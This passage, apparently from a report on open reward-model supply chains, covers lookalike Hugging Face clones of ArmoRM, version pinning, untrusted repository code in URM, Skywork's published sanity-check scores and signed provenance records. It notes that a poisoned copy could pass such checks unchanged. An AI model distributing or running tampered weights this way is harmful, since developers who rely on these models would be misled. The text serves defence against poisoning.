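The uploading account is worth checking because anyone can upload a copy under a similar name. The *aromarm clone* on Hugging Face is a copy of ArmoRM with a misspelled name and almost no description. It had only 11 downloads and may be harmless, but users can't tell from its page whether the weights match the original.

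Developers should also record the exact version they tested and keep loading it. RLHFlow's *ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1* repository had a history of 11 changes in late 2024. The latest affected only the description, but software that always fetches the newest version would also pick up any change to the weights.

ArmoRM and URM need a further check because they come with their own code. A user who follows LxzGordon's instructions for URM allows Python code from the repository to run. The weights are in safetensors, a format designed to store numbers without executable code, but that does not protect against malicious code in the accompanying Python files.

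Skywork publishes expected scores for a simple arithmetic problem about sharing apples. Its Llama-based model should score the correct answer 23.0 and the wrong one about 3.59. The same model gives scores of 23.125 and 3.58 when it runs in SGLang, so a small difference is not a sign of tampering. A poisoned copy could easily pass this test, since an attacker would have no reason to change the scores for this problem.

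Nguyen and colleagues cite a proposal for publishers to sign their models and attach a verifiable record of how each one was made. A signature alone would not stop a dishonest publisher. But a full record of every dataset and every model used to filter it would let developers trace a known fault, such as Skywork's 4,957 overlapping pairs, to all the checkpoints that learned from it.
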